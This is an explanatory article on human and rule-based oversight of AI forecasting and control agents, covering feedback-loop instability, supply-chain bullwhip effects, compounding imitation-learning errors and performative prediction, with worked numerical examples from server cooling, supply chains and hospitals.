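# Human and rule-based oversight of AI agents that forecast and control: how it limits cascading harm

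## What are forecasting and control agents, and what does it mean to oversee them?

Forecasting and control agents are computer programs that predict how a measured quantity will change and, in many cases, act on the prediction. They trade shares, dose insulin, cool buildings and move work between computers. Overseeing them means having people, or fixed rules that people wrote in advance, stop or correct what the programs do. The subject draws on control engineering, the study of how people work alongside automation and, in the last few years, research into agents that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The main concern is that an agent's actions change the data it reads next, so a small error can return in the next round and spread to other systems. Much of what engineers know about preventing this comes from older automation rather than from models trained on data.

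### The loop in a cooled room

A room of computer servers has one thermometer and a bank of fans. The thermometer gives a reading every five minutes, and these readings, in time order, form a time series. A forecast is an estimate of future values in the series, and its horizon is the number of steps ahead it covers. A common score for forecasts is the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between forecast and reading. For example, forecasts of 25, 26 and 27 °C against three readings of 25 °C have a mean absolute error of 1 °C. *TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses this measure.

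A controller is whatever turns readings into fan speeds. A thermostat does this with no forecast at all. A controller that does use a forecast repeats three steps:

1. Forecast from history. Call the readings and fan speeds so far h(t). A model f estimates the next temperature if the fans stay as they are: ŷ(t+1) = f(h(t)). Say the answer is 27 °C.
2. Action from forecast. A policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, sets the fans: a(t) = π(h(t), ŷ(t+1)). The target is 24 °C, so the fans go from 40 to 70 percent.
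3. Next observation shaped by the action. The room responds: y(t+1) = g(y(t), a(t), w(t)), where w(t) stands for everything the controller does not set, such as the servers' workload or a door that someone left open. The thermometer now reads 24.5 °C, and that reading joins the history.

The third step makes this a closed loop, meaning that the agent's actions change the measurements it reads next. Without that step, the system would have no effect on what it forecasts, just as a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. Engineers design f and π, but g is a property of the room, and nobody knows it exactly.

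*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) defines the policy of a crop-growing agent in nearly the same form, with a history that alternates observations and actions. Past actions belong in the history because a reading of 24 °C with the fans at 70 percent indicates a hotter workload than the same reading with the fans at 40 percent.

A control agent is a system that repeatedly measures a process and acts to steer it, often using a forecast. A forecasting agent predicts future values of a time series and chooses its own data, tools or next steps. It does not have to act on the process.

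### Forecasts that people read and forecasts that trigger actions

The forecast of 27 °C can go to a screen, where a technician reads it and decides what to do, or straight into the policy that sets the fans. The technician might know that the thermometer is faulty and reject a strange value before it affects the fans.

Google's 2016 AI system for data-centre cooling only made recommendations, which operators carried out, but its successor controls the cooling itself (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* attributes the change to feedback from the people who ran the sites.

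The newer system follows the three steps closely. According to the trade site Cooling Post, it takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system then picks the actions predicted to use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It therefore makes a forecast for each candidate action in every round, whereas the system in the room above made only one forecast. Google replaced human approval of each step with other checks. The local control system verifies the chosen actions before carrying them out, and ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms and noted that operators still supervise.

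### Agents that run on language models

Google's system used neural networks that predict energy use from sensor data. From 2025 onwards, researchers also gave language models the forecasting work that a human analyst used to do: cleaning the data, choosing a model, testing it and explaining the result. TimeSeriesScientist splits this work among four agents. A Curator finds missing values and outliers and repairs the series. A Planner picks candidate models from a library and tunes them on held-back data. A Forecaster uses either the best model or a combination of several, and a Reporter writes up the forecast with confidence intervals and reasons. The output is a document for a person to read. On eight public benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues measured errors that were on average 10.4 percent lower than those of statistical methods and 38.2 percent lower than those of other language-model approaches.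 The benchmarks are recorded series, so the scores don't measure what would happen if a machine acted on the forecasts.

Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turned designs of this kind into a research programme called agentic time series forecasting. They object to the usual formulation, in which a model maps a fixed history to a fixed horizon in a single pass, because expert forecasters also select information, doubt their first answer and revise it. They propose a cycle of perception, planning, action, reflection and memory. "Action" here mostly means calling a tool, such as running a statistical test, fetching outside information or fitting a model. Making the forecast also counts as an action. An agent can therefore be agentic in this sense without controlling any physical equipment, such as a fan.

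This is a position paper with no experiments, but it compares three ways to build a forecasting agent, and the choice affects oversight. A predefined workflow is stable and easy to debug, but rigid. An agent that learns its forecasting decisions by trial and reward can find new strategies, but it is unstable in training and hard to interpret. A hybrid keeps the workflow and allows learning only at chosen points. An overseer would probably prefer the workflow or the hybrid, since both have known places to put a check. Cheng and colleagues warn that repeated reasoning can propagate errors, and that responsibility becomes unclear once forecasts drive actions.

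*LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 47 published systems in which a language model makes at least one decision that changes a multi-step workflow. Of these, 28 produce forecasts, answers, synthetic data, alarms or diagnoses. The other 19 support decisions: nine in trading, eight in traffic and two in power grids. Even these 19 rarely reach the third step of the loop in the real world. Researchers usually test the traffic agents in simulators, and a trading test that replays recorded prices omits the third step because recorded prices cannot respond to an order.

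Kaushik and colleagues' crop agent manages a simulated wheat field for 241 days with no human approval, choosing each day whether to irrigate, fertilise or do nothing. It did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) in the weather that controller had trained on, and better when the researchers changed the place, year and soil. One language-model agent proposes an action and a second reviews it. The reviewer may adjust the amount but may not change the type of action or cancel it. A deterministic program, the Execution Safety Guard, then checks that the action is valid and within preset limits, so it would allow an unnecessary dose of fertiliser within those limits.

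There is little evidence from real buildings. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, 2026). Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 were only simulated. The two control pilots describe the same real office, where a language model cut energy use by 47.9 percent over about seven and a half weeks. The reviewers class even this system as human-in-the-loop.

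*ThermoLLM* (2026) cites what appears to be the same office result and calls such control "already highly feasible". The two verdicts are compatible, because a few good weeks in one office show that a language model can run the cooling but provide little evidence about rare faults, which an overseer needs to know about. The review covers papers up to March 2026 and mostly concerns older models such as GPT-4, so its judgments of ability will become outdated sooner than its count of field trials.

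*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes designs ranging from language models that adjust actuators directly to language models that coordinate existing controllers. In a building, a model of the second kind might propose a new target temperature every hour while an ordinary thermostat controls the fans.

### Forms of oversight

One form of oversight is approval before action, or a human in the loop. The agent proposes a fan speed, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Another is supervision during action, or a human on the loop, where the agent sets the fans by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Google's operators have this role, and ITPro reported that a human can take over when an action looks too risky. A third is audit, where someone examines afterwards what the agent did and why. Auditing a closed loop requires a loop record, a log that links each forecast to the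 corresponding model, policy, action, human override and outcome. The last form, hard rules, needs no person at the moment of action.

These types of oversight differ in what happens when the responsible person is asleep. Under approval, the fans keep their old setting, which may be dangerous if the room is heating up. Under supervision, the agent's command goes through. Someone finds the problem in an audit the next morning. A hard rule still applies.

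Neubauer and colleagues use a different scale with four levels. At the lower two, a person makes the decision with the model's advice or reviews the model's output before anyone uses it. At the upper two, the model issues commands without prior approval; one level covers low-stakes control of comfort settings, and the other covers safety-critical equipment. They found four studies at the low-stakes level and none at the safety-critical level. The scale has no separate level for systems in which a person watches and can step in, although Google describes its own system this way. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, make a simpler distinction between advisory systems, which rank options for a human, and autonomous policies. They add that designers often don't specify when a deployed agent must stop or how to undo what it has done.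 A supervisor who has no defined way to stop the agent can only watch it.

### Hard rules and soft warnings

A hard rule is a fixed limit, enforced by software or hardware, that neither the agent nor a hurried operator can override. In the server room, it might keep the fans at 50 percent or above while the thermometer reads above 27 °C, and it would be built into the fan unit, where the agent can't change it. A soft warning is an alert that a person can dismiss to let the action go ahead, such as a message that the requested speed looks unusually low, with a button to continue. Both can use the same threshold and even the same wording, but only the hard rule still blocks the action if someone presses the button without reading the message.

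A language model usually follows an instruction in its prompt, such as "Never set the fans below 50 percent", but the instruction is not a hard rule. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, settings or equipment capacity, and they call for constraints in code outside the language model. They also want a simple, well-understood fallback controller that takes over when the agent stops. They found no formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the equipment in the control prototypes they reviewed. The crop agent's guard comes closer to such a layer because it is ordinary code that every action must pass, but so far it has protected only a simulated field.

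A hard rule may block a command, hand control to the fallback, or change the command to a permitted one, as a safety filter does. The rule still depends on its inputs. If the thermometer sticks at 22 °C, the fan rule above never takes effect.

### A wrong forecast and a cascade

Suppose the model forecasts 24 °C when the room is heading for 27 °C. The fans stay slow and the room warms. Five minutes later the thermometer reads 26 °C, and the fans speed up. One forecast was wrong, but the next reading revealed the error and nothing else failed. Working systems routinely recover from errors like this.

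A cascade is a chain in which one error causes further errors or failures, in the same loop or in connected systems. The same bad forecast can start one. The fans stay slow, and the hot servers cut their own speed to protect their chips. A scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, treats the slowdown as a shortage of capacity and moves jobs to the room next door. That room's cooling agent has no such load in its historical data, so its forecast is also too low. Apart from the first forecast, every part of this chain may have worked as its designers intended. Whether a bad forecast leads to a cascade depends on which systems respond to its effects and how strongly they react, not only on the size of the first error.

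Errors can also pass from one stage of a forecasting agent to the next before any action is taken. Chen and colleagues list this among the documented failures of time series agents, and they advise designers to log what each stage passes on so that mistakes don't reach later stages unnoticed. If a Curator deletes a real temperature spike as an outlier, the Planner may choose a model for smooth data, and the Forecaster will miss the next spike. A person who reads the resulting report can discard that one wrong forecast, but if the same agent is connected to the fans, its mistake enters the control loop.

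Oversight of a loop therefore has limited time to correct an error. The detection delay is how long a rule or a person takes to recognize an error after it starts. The time to harm is how long the error takes to cause irreversible damage. If the servers suffer permanent damage twenty minutes after the fans should have sped up, a technician who notices after five minutes can still prevent it if the fix takes less than fifteen.

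## How does a small error grow into a cascade?

The wrong forecast in the server room did little harm when the next reading exposed it and the fans responded at once. An error can grow if the correction arrives late, if each forecast enlarges a change before passing it on, if a mistake takes the agent into conditions it has never met, or if many agents make the same move together. The mathematics of these mechanisms mostly predates language models and also applies to thermostats and people. It also indicates how soon an overseer could notice the problem.

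### Corrections that arrive late

Let x(t) be the gap between the room's temperature and its target at step t, so that x = 1 means 1 °C too warm. A controller removes a fraction k of the gap it sees, but its reading is d steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The fraction k is the gain. With k = 0.8 and no delay, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04. With a delay, the controller goes on correcting a gap that has already closed. The gap dies out only if

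0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)),

a condition that Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. The upper limit on the gain is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.618 with two steps and 0.445 with three.

The table follows k = 0.8 for a room that was on target until a 1 °C error appeared at step 0.

| Step | No delay | One-step delay | Two-step delay |
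|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.40 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.56 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.55 | −1.08 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.15 |

In the last column, the first correction takes effect at step 3 and nearly closes the gap, leaving 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But the readings from steps 1 and 2 still show a gap of 1, so the controller subtracts 0.8 twice more, and the room ends up 1.4 °C too cold. The controller then overcorrects in the other direction, and by step 20 the room is 4.5 °C too warm. Real fans cannot run below zero or above full speed, so the swings would stop growing once the fans were alternating between off and full speed.

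An approval step can cause this by itself. Suppose the equipment adds only one step of delay, so a gain of 0.8 is safe. The owner then asks a technician to approve every command, which takes five minutes and adds another step. The limit on the gain drops from 1 to 0.618 and the loop becomes unstable, even though the technician has approved only commands that were right for the readings they were based on. Lowering the gain to 0.4 would restore stability. The room would overshoot by 0.52 °C, then by about 0.25 °C, and settle, but the system would respond more slowly to a real emergency. Alternatively, the agent could recalculate its command from the newest reading after the technician agrees.

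A person watching the two-step room would probably be reassured at step 3, when the gap is down to 0.2 °C. The first clear warning comes at step 5, after 25 minutes, when the room is further from its target than it was at the start. A second, larger peak on the warm side comes at step 10. Matsunaga's proof also shows that at the stability limit the swings repeat every 4d + 2 steps, or every 50 minutes in this room. Regular swings of about that length point to a delay rather than a changing workload. These signs are slow to appear for servers that suffer permanent damage after twenty minutes. It's better to measure the gain and the delay before switching the agent on, since the limit follows from those two numbers.

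### Forecasts that amplify orders

Supply chains have delays too, and their forecasts enlarge each change. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used Pampers nappies at a steady rate, while shops' orders fluctuated and the orders reaching the company fluctuated even more. They named this the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much of it comes from forecasting. In their model a shop forecasts daily demand as the average of the last p days. It aims to hold enough stock for L days, where L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of day t arrives at the start of day t + L. Each day it orders whatever it sold, plus any change in its stock target. When the averaging window moves forward a day, the newest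 sale D(t−1) enters and the oldest drops out, so the order is

q(t) = (1 + L/p)·D(t−1) − (L/p)·D(t−p−1).

If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the squared coefficients:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5 this is 2.12. Suppose customers buy 100 units every day except one, when they buy 110. The shop then orders 114, and five days later it orders 96. A wholesaler who applies the same rule to the shop's orders will order about 120, and the next company up the supply chain will order about 127.

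The formula is exact for a shop with no safety stock and a lower bound for one that keeps some. It assumes the shop can return surplus stock free of charge, although simulations by Chen, Drezner and colleagues suggested that this assumption matters little.

When companies see only the orders they receive, the ratios multiply. Three stages give 2.12³, or about 9.5 times the variance of customer demand. Simchi-Levi's lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* also gives the figure for when every company sees the shop's sales. The lead times then add up to 6, and the ratio is 1 + 12/5 + 72/25 = 6.28. Sharing the sales data removes about a third of the amplification.

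An extra day for approval also does harm here. It raises L from 2 to 3, which increases the ratio to 2.92 for one stage and almost 25 for three. A longer averaging window reduces the amplification. With p = 10 and the original lead time, three stages multiply the variance by only 3.2, but the forecast takes longer to reflect a lasting change in demand. A shop that never updates its stock target creates no bullwhip effect, because it orders exactly what it sold. So the amplification comes from sensible companies revising their targets whenever they see new data, and it happens even when nobody forecasts badly.

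People often add a mistake of their own by overlooking corrections already under way. In the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain from shop to factory, players tend not to count the stock they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. Language-model agents do the same, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026). The fan controller with old readings also makes this mistake, since it corrects a gap that earlier commands are already closing.

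In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave language models all four roles in the beer game. The agents did well on average, and the best set-up had costs up to 80 percent lower than those of student teams. But costs varied widely between runs of the same game. Over 30 runs, agents built on GPT-5 mini had a mean cost of 3,927 and a worst cost of 8,644. The researchers then held customer demand at four units a week, so there was nothing to forecast. Orders still differed from run to run, and the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this an "agent bullwhip" because the variation comes from the agents' own decisions.

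Long and colleagues found that asking a model many times and taking the most common answer did not make its orders steadier, whether they used 10 or 100 answers per order. They argue that the models lack a sound ordering policy, so more answers mostly repeat the same error. A fixed budget that no order could exceed cut costs by 25 to 41 percent for three of the models, but by only 3 percent for the strongest. Training the strongest model on simulated supply chains lowered its worst cost from 2,847 to 1,353.

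Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, ran a similar pilot with three small, more recent models over 12 periods. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand at the shop and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. A textbook ordering rule in the same game also amplified variance, by about 6 times at the shop and 41 times at the far end when nothing disrupted supply. Two of the models ordered nothing in roughly half of their decisions and then ordered in bulk, even though the game has no fixed charge per order to justify this. The exact ratios are unreliable, since one went from 8 to 134 when Amar repeated games with identical demand.

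The agents in that game could post messages, most of which shared orders, stock levels or forecasts, yet the bullwhip effect persisted. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that sharing information reduced order variance for all four types of language-model team. Both findings fit the formula, in which sharing data reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Customers are the last to notice a bullwhip. In every one of Amar's games with language models, the shop met at least 94 percent of customer demand, so someone who monitored only customer service would have seen almost nothing wrong. Someone who compares orders with sales can see on the first day that ten extra sales produced fourteen extra orders. The manager at the top of the chain sees an order for 127 and cannot tell that customers bought 110. Measuring the variance ratio takes much longer, because a dozen periods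 give a very noisy estimate.

The log should also distinguish an order of zero from no decision. In Amar's first round, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. The resulting swings looked like the agent's behaviour but were partly due to a technical fault.

### Mistakes that lead into unfamiliar conditions

A controller can also learn by copying another's decisions, a method known as imitation learning. Suppose the fan agent learned from a year of an experienced operator's decisions. In the conditions that the operator usually met, it picks a wrong fan speed once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, it would make about 0.3 mistakes a day, since a day has 288 five-minute steps.

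The operator kept the room between 23 and 25 °C, so the records contain no example of what to do at 28 °C. If a mistake lets the room get that hot, the error rate of one in 1,000 no longer applies, because nobody measured it there. In the worst case, the agent gets every remaining step wrong. With an error rate ε and a horizon of T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end are then wrong. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over the day's steps gives about 38 expected mistakes. Doubling the horizon to two days raises the total to 138, nearly four times as many.

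Ross and Bagnell proved the general version in 2010. If J is the expected total cost, with at most 1 per step, a policy π that copies an expert π* satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For one day in the server room, the extra cost is therefore at most 83. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples where the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon, so no proof could remove the square without further assumptions.

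Corrections during operation limit the damage from a mistake because they return the system to familiar conditions. If the operator checks the room every hour and fixes whatever has gone wrong, a mistake can spoil at most 12 steps. The expected number of spoiled steps falls from 38 a day to about 1.9, and doubling the running time only doubles it. This assumes the operator notices every problem and can always fix it.

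Ross and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the agent itself gets into. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the square returns.

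Their training method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims to reduce this second kind of ε:

1. The expert runs the system, and the agent learns from the record.
2. The agent runs the system, gets into situations of its own making, and the expert notes what the right action would have been in each.
3. The agent learns again from all the records so far, and the process returns to step 2.

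After a few rounds, the training data include hot rooms and what to do about them. The expert has to supply the answers, because an agent retrained on its own actions could learn its own mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It does not solve the problem when the agent has no way to recover from a mistake, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case it cannot improve on plain copying.

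Fan speeds raise a further difficulty because they vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The result covers agents whose actions change smoothly with the readings and contain no randomness beyond simple noise. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult case, applying no control ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. This is a strong argument for being able to switch the agent off in systems that are stable without it, but a hot server room is not stable without control. Two remedies worked in theory or simulation. One was to have the agent commit to several actions at a time instead of reacting to each reading, and the other was to collect expert data from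 a wider range of conditions.

A language model's earlier mistakes can also make it more likely to make new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models every number and instruction they needed to keep a running total, then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more often it got the hundredth turn wrong. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, so the problem is probably smaller in current agents than in those of 2025. However, even an agent that isn't misled by its past mistakes still has to deal with the conditions they created.

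Even a constant error rate limits how long an agent can run unattended. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects errors, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At a 99 percent success rate, that is 69 steps, or under six hours in the server room. At 99.9 percent, it is 693 steps, or more than two days.

An overseer can get the earliest warning here by comparing each reading with the range in the training data. A reading of 26 °C is already outside that range, so a rule can raise an alarm before the agent makes a second mistake. Errors in an agent's reasoning are harder to measure but may be visible just as early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of language-model teams that mostly answered research questions. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the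 run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool raised a concern in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error.

Wang and colleagues used a language model for the annotation, and the tasks involved no physical control, so the percentages may not carry over to a cooling system. They do suggest that the log would often contain something for a separate reviewer to find. Stopping the agent and restoring it to its state just before the error would have been less useful, because that would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the other 60, the fault often lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

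### Agents that react together, and systems with no slack

So far each loop has had one agent. Now suppose four rooms share a supply of chilled water, and an agent in each room adjusts the supply when the water is too warm. Each agent corrects 30 percent of the gap, with a delay of one step. One agent alone has a gain of 0.3, far below the limit of 1. But the four agents read the same thermometer and act at the same time, so their gains add up to 1.2, and the water temperature swings more and more widely. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this problem. If each agent acted in one randomly chosen step out of four, the average gain would fall back to 0.3.

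Shared errors add up in a similar way. If 100 agents make independent errors of typical size σ, many cancel and the total is typically about 10σ. If all 100 make the same error, the total is 100σ. Agents that use the same model and data are closer to the second case. In the failed voting experiment in the beer game, asking one model 100 times did not produce 100 independent opinions.

Such a loop can form in an electricity grid. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, describe grids where demand forecasts set the price, which then shifts demand. If thousands of car chargers delay charging until the same cheap hour, they can create a new peak in demand. Automated traders form a similar loop when they respond to the same falling prices, as in the 2010 flash crash.

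Each agent's log shows a modest and reasonable action, so an overseer has to look at the total. In the chilled-water example, an overseer who adds up the four commands before they take effect sees a planned correction of 1.2 times the gap, which is more than is needed. Without that sum, the overseer first sees the error on the shared thermometer after fifteen minutes, when the water is further below its target than it was above it.

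Agents can also disturb one another without sharing a signal. Suppose two rooms each have an agent that corrects 69 percent of the gap between the room's temperature and its target, after a one-step delay. Either room would be stable alone. But when room B is hot, its scheduler sends work to room A, which warms A by 40 percent of B's gap. When room A is hot, its extra cooling also reaches room B and cools it by 40 percent of A's gap. Matsunaga extended the stability condition to pairs like this. The link between the rooms lowers the stability limit from 1 to 0.68, while the combined gain from own and cross effects is about 0.8. The pair is therefore unstable, and its temperature swings grow by about 6 percent per step, doubling in an hour.

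After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied such connections on the scale of whole industries. He argued that major accidents become almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity, in AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Normal Accidents*, means that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. In a tightly coupled system, Perrow writes in *Normal Accidents*, processing cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers are those the designers built in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise substitutes.

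Perrow's preference for systems that can wait is compatible with the finding that delay destabilises a loop, because he favours slack between systems and the finding concerns delay inside a correction. Slack helps contain a disturbance. For example, a tank of chilled water lets the cooling plant stop for ten minutes without any agent having to react. Delay inside a correction is usually harmful because agents that act on a ten-minute-old reading respond at full strength to a situation that has passed.

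*Beyond Normal Accidents* calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what engineers can do. The calculations above partly support that criticism, since anyone who knows the gains, delays and connections can find the instability before it happens. The calculations help less with connections that nobody has written down, which complex systems tend to have.

In a tightly coupled system, the first alarm an overseer sees often comes from somewhere other than the original fault. In the 2025 Amazon cloud outage, for instance, a fault in one service spread to others that depended on it. When the scheduler moves jobs out of the hot room, the technician next door sees a rising temperature but finds nothing wrong with the local fans, sensors or agent. If the technician's screen shows each job's origin, they can tell that the extra load came from outside as soon as the jobs arrive.

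## Why can an agent's own data hide its mistakes?

An overseer normally judges an agent's forecasts by comparing them with what happened next. In a closed loop, what happens next depends partly on the agent. When the server-room model forecast 27 °C, the fans sped up and the thermometer read 24.5 °C. The log therefore records an error of 2.5 °C, even if the room would have reached 27 °C with slow fans. This effect can make an agent's forecasts look better or worse than they are, depending on how people and machines respond to them.

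### An alert that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a hospital ward has 100 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate unless treated. A model flags 15 of these 20 and 10 others. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 12 of the 15 deteriorations. Precision is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, and recall is the share of deteriorating patients the model flagged.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | In the log |
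|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 15 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 5 of 75 | 5 of 75 |
| Precision | 15/25 = 60% | 3/25 = 12% |
| Recall | 15/20 = 75% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

A more effective treatment would lower the scores further, and one that prevented all 15 cases would reduce both precision and recall to zero. If staff ignored a list of 25 names drawn at random, its precision would average 20 percent. A manager who compared the two logs on precision alone would keep the random list.

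In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) describe this bias in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. They warn that a monitoring system that ignores the bias can raise alarms about a model that still works, or fail to detect that a model has stopped working.

### A forecast that makes itself come true

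The opposite happens when people respond to a bad forecast by giving up. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy. It treats only those a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

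Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour group and 40 of the fast-tumour group survived six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of the fast-tumour group survive. A common score for such models is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die within six months. In the ward, the alerts saved 12 patients from deteriorating, but the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

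A rising AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whom staff treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed this for a simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone or no one. They also proved that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing. So an overseer should not treat an unchanged score as reassuring either.

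### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ(Z; θ) its error on a case Z, and D(θ) the distribution of cases that arises when people act on that model. Its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

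A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible PR. A performatively stable model θₛ is the best one for the data that it produces itself:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining a stable model on its own data just returns the same model.

For example, a bank may charge more interest when a model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Suppose 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 adds 0.2 points to the actual risk. If the model predicts 70 percent, 74 percent default. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 74 percent, which raises the default rate to 74.8 percent. With repeated retraining, both settle at 75 percent. The forecast is then correct, but 5 of those 75 points come from the extra interest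 the bank charged because of the forecast.

These numbers follow a coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the optimal model differs from the stable one. Here the optimal model would predict a default rate of 83 percent and produce one of 77 percent. Its squared error is lower than the stable model's because it makes borrowers more predictable. Choosing the model with the lowest error on its own data can therefore mean choosing one that overstates the risk and pushes more people into default.

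Retraining settles in this example because each change is only a fifth as large as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles whenever the error function has a suitable curvature and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the condition on how the data respond. They showed that any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight will reach a stable mixture of models. In their view, this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback.

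A stable model can still be a bad one. For example, a bakery's customers might want 90 loaves and 110 loaves on alternating days. Each day the bakery bakes the average of the last two days' sales, which is its forecast, and throws away what it doesn't sell. If it starts at 100 loaves, it sells 90 and then 100, so the forecast falls to 95, then to 92.5, and eventually to 90. From then on the bakery sells exactly what it forecast every day, so its sales log contains no errors, even though 20 customers leave without bread on every busy day.

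Xie and colleagues extended this work to time series, where an action changes the state of the process and therefore every later reading, not only the outcome the model predicted. They call the resulting records AI-shaped trajectories. For instance, flat sales may mean that demand is steady, or that demand is erratic and the agent restocked in time. The sales figures can be identical in both cases, so they alone can't show which one occurred. Xie and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiments.

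### Retraining on outcomes that the model changed

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on such records. They used 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10 percent of patients died. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The false alarm then enters the next training set as a correct prediction.

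The model initially flagged 20 percent of the patients who would survive. This false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates when doctors trusted the model completely, but the AUC stayed flat even on test records that the model could not affect. Retraining had raised the risk scores without changing the order of the patients much, and the AUC measures only the order. The process reaches its limit when the model flags everyone. Every patient in the new records then counts as a death, so the model is stable and its predictions always match those records.

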